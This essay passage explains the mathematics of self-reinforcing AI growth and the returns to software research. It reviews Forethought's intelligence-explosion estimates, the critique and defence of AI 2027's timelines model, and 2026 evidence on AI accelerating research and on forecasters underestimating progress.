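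### Growth that feeds on itself

Many forecasts use some version of the equation

dS/dt = kS^p

The state variable S stands for AI capability or for software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p determines how the pace changes as S rises. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, kS^(p − 1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as AI improves. If p is 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate keeps rising.

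Starting from S = 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is

S = (1 − (p − 1)kt)^(−1/(p − 1))

When p is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and S becomes infinite at t = 1/((p − 1)k). With k at 0.5 a year, S grows as follows:

| year | p = 0.9 | p = 1.0 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 1,000 | about 22,000 | infinite |

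With p at 1.1, S grows 1,024-fold in the first ten years, again in the next five, and again in the next two and a half. Each such increase takes half as long as the one before, so S grows without limit as year 20 approaches. With p at 0.9, growth slows, and by year 20 the growth rate is half its starting value.

The curves differ little at first, so early data are a poor guide to p, especially since a forecaster has to estimate k from the same data. Suppose the true curve is the exponential one (p = 1), and S reaches 7.4 after four years. The curve for p = 0.9 has the same start and end points if k is 0.554, and so does the curve for p = 1.1 if k is 0.453. Between those points, both stay within about 5% of the exponential. Nobody could tell the three apart with a handful of measurements that are each off by 10%. Yet by year 20, S is about 1,700 for p = 0.9, 22,000 for the exponential and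 19 billion for p = 1.1, and the p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite two years later.

### Runaway growth without a fold

This is a threshold model because moving p past 1 changes the kind of outcome. But it describes runaway growth, not the kind of jump that catastrophe theory classifies. In the budworm model, an outbreak begins when the stable low density disappears. The growth equation has no stable state to lose or jump to, because S keeps growing at every positive value. It also has no hysteresis, because the percentage growth rate starts to fall as soon as p drops below 1.

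Growth can't become infinite in practice, because it is limited by computing power, electricity, the time that experiments take and the efficiency of the best possible algorithm. If software can improve only 1,000-fold, and growth follows the equation until then, software reaches that limit after 20 years with p at 0.9, 14 years with p at 1 and 10 years with p at 1.1. If it can improve a trillion-fold, the same exponents give about 300, 55 and 19 years. The exponent therefore matters most when the limit is far away, so a forecaster also has to estimate how far away it is.

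### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers usually estimate a related number, r, the returns to software research. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If C is the effort to date, then S = C^r. Once AI systems do all the research, C grows at a rate proportional to S, because better software supplies more research labour on the same computers. Together these give

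dS/dt ∝ S^(2 − 1/r)

So p = 2 − 1/r, and the threshold for r is also 1. Exponents p of 0.9 and 1.1 correspond to returns r of 0.91 and 1.11.

Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion is plausible. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, followed up with *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The paper holds computing power fixed and simulates the loop in which better AI adds research labour, which improves AI again. The result depends mainly on how much software progress speeds up when AI first takes over the research, the value of r, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

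Forethought let r range from 0.4 to 3.6. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a log scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. The simulations gave a roughly 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace into one year, and a roughly 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years' worth.

In the short run, the initial speed-up can matter as much as r. Suppose that software efficiency now triples every year, and that automation at first makes progress eight times faster. According to the simple equation, if r is 0.8, which is below the threshold, the first year still brings about four years' worth of progress, although the pace slows over time. If r is 1, the first year brings eight years' worth. If r is 1.2, S becomes infinite after about eight months, though in practice it would reach a limit first.

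*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and extend below 1. The article also warns that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are "very imperfect".

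Suppose that software efficiency triples in a year while the total research effort to date doubles. Then r is log 3/log 2, or 1.58. Now suppose that the doubling counted only researchers, and that the effort really quadrupled once the extra computing power they used for experiments is included. Then r is log 3/log 4, or 0.79. The software improved by the same amount in both cases, but an r above 1 implies an explosion and an r below 1 implies a slowdown.

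Estimates are also difficult because researchers made their past discoveries while their computing power was growing fast, but Forethought's loop keeps it fixed. If some of the past gains came from larger experiments, an estimate that credits all those gains to research labour is too high for the loop. A modeller can correct for this only by guessing how well extra labour can replace extra experiments.

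The published estimates also amount to few independent measurements. Forethought acknowledges in its follow-up that both it and the paper by Eth and Davidson draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. A reader commenting on the version posted on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the estimates were guesses by five employees of AI labs, and feared that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Critics of the Gartree study had called a similar fault spurious quantization. Forethought does, however, make the uncertainty about r clear by giving a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

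Experiments could narrow that range more than further analysis of old data. For instance, an AI company could give similar research teams the same computing power but different amounts of AI help, then measure how much each team improved the efficiency of a model. But the same returns might not apply to systems far more capable than today's.

### AI 2027 and the shrinking doubling time

The best-known dispute over such an exponent concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass humans. A separate timelines model estimated the arrival of the first "superhuman coder", a system that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply.

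One part of that model extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks they can complete with a given success rate. The evaluation group METR had found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The timelines model gave considerable weight to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

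In the growth equation, this corresponds to p = 1 + log₂(1/0.9), or about 1.15. Infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long in total as the first. If the first takes six months, the curves compare as follows.

| growth in time horizon | constant doubling time | each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| about 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| about 1 million-fold (20 doublings) | 10 years | 4.4 years |
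| about 1 billion-fold (30 doublings) | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| infinite | never | 5 years |

The starting point has little effect on the timing on the faster curve. If today's systems had a time horizon a thousandth as long, the last thousandfold increase, bringing total growth to a billionfold, would take less than five extra months, compared with five years on the exponential. The timing depends much more on the assumption that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. If each were 5% shorter, the time horizon would become infinite after ten years instead of five. If each were 15% shorter, it would do so after three years and four months.

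The modellers had reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards. Going from one-month to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. And a system that could work on projects of any length as well as people do would have an infinite time horizon. These are sensible arguments that doublings will become easier at some point, but they don't show that this has already begun or that 10% is the right figure.

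In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the faster curve had neither a strong conceptual justification nor good support in the data. As with the three exponents fitted to four years of growth, the same measurements were compatible with several very different futures. Lifland, the model's main author, checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He had released an updated model on 8 June, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied to it.

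Some objections were about plain errors that don't depend on anyone's view of the exponent. *The practical value of flawed models*, a largely sympathetic response to the critique, mentions two. In the simulations, AI reached its maximum score on a benchmark at considerably different dates from those the fitted curve implied. The team had also been showing the public a different curve from the one the simulations used.

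Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied at length some months later, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of the criticisms but accepted that the original had "important limitations and a few outright errors". They denied that these faults made the model a bad one. Correcting the problems that titotal and another reader, Peter Johnson, had found moved one of the model's median dates for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. This nearly doubled the expected wait from the scenario's publication, from 28 months to 55.

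By then Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 because of events since publication, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model of both timelines and takeoff, and its forecast again depended heavily on the assumed strength of the feedback. It put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 Lifland was still discussing the question "When do time horizons go infinite?" in AXRP's episode *50*, a podcast interview about the scenario.

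### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading labs, so the loop was no longer purely hypothetical. But Google's October safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

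A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different answer. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to the safety report figures it cites, the share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from nearly 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88% of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

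Both statements can be true. Suppose that coding takes up 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times faster. The whole project then takes 64% as long, so it goes about 1.6 times faster. If later discoveries are also harder to make, that gain may only keep progress on its old trend. AI help would still be a major factor, because progress would have slowed without it. However, the report is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement in an interview and has an interest in making the lab look successful.

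A steadily rising index does not determine p either. Suppose an index I rises by one point a year. If S is I itself, p is 0. If S is e^I, growth is exponential and p is 1. If S is 1/(10 − I), then dS/dt = S², so p is 2 and S becomes infinite when I reaches 10. All three fit the same steady rise in I, so choosing between them requires a judgment about how much each one-point gain adds to S. Software efficiency has an advantage here because it has a natural unit, the computing power needed to reach a given result.

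Rising spending can also look like feedback. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. If companies spend more each year, k rises, and progress can be faster than exponential even if AI contributes nothing to the research. Such growth would end when spending levelled off, whereas a real feedback loop with p above 1 would continue until something else limited it.

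### Forecasters who expected too little

Recent forecasting errors are a reason not to treat sceptical assumptions about AI progress as the safe choice. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

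Some of the misses were very large. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July.

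These results show that most forecasters got the pace of progress wrong, but they could still have had the exponent right. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends, and progress then followed the new one. That is mostly an error in k in the growth equation. Todd also regrets giving too little weight to further acceleration, but acceleration can come from spending as well as from feedback.

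*AI 2027* has been one of the most accurate forecasts, according to Todd, who writes that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, though that figure comes from the AI Futures Project's own assessment. Revenue was higher than the scenario projected. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

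This success doesn't show that the 10% assumption is correct. Eighteen months into the worked example, S is 2.06 with p at 0.9, 2.12 with p at 1 and 2.18 with p at 1.1, so a forecaster using the wrong exponent would have been almost exactly right up to that point. titotal's objections to the model are therefore compatible with Todd's favorable assessment of the scenario.

Over a longer period, the pace of events relative to the forecast can reveal a wrong exponent. If only k is too high, events move at a constant fraction of the forecast pace, but if p is too high, that fraction falls as S grows. Suppose a forecaster assumes p = 1.1 when the true value is 1, with k at 0.5 in both cases. Measured from the start, events average 89% of the forecast pace by the time S has grown tenfold, 80% by a hundredfold and 72% by a thousandfold. For *AI 2027*, a fraction that kept falling would count against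 its forecast of faster-than-exponential growth, provided the assessors measured it the same way each time and allowed for changes in spending.

### Why publish a model that may be wrong?

The modellers' best defence is that everyone who plans for the future relies on some forecast of AI, whether or not they write it down. A government that plans its schools and pensions as if AI will stay roughly as it is has in effect set k close to zero. Nobody can check that unwritten assumption for errors. titotal and Johnson could find the errors in the timelines model because its equations and code were public, and a 27-month correction followed. The reply argues that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that vibes combined with a model are better than vibes alone.

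That is a good reason to publish a model, but a weaker reason to trust its median. Explicit models can mislead for a long time. The economist Paul Samuelson predicted in several editions of his textbook that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and the numbers probably made the forecast more persuasive than a plain opinion. A forecaster can reduce this danger by showing the date for each of several exponents that fit the data about equally well, instead of combining them into one median.

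Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can prepare people for a conflict even though nobody can predict its course. The comparison suits the scenario better than the timelines model, because players can learn how they might respond to an invasion without believing it will start on the date the game assumes.
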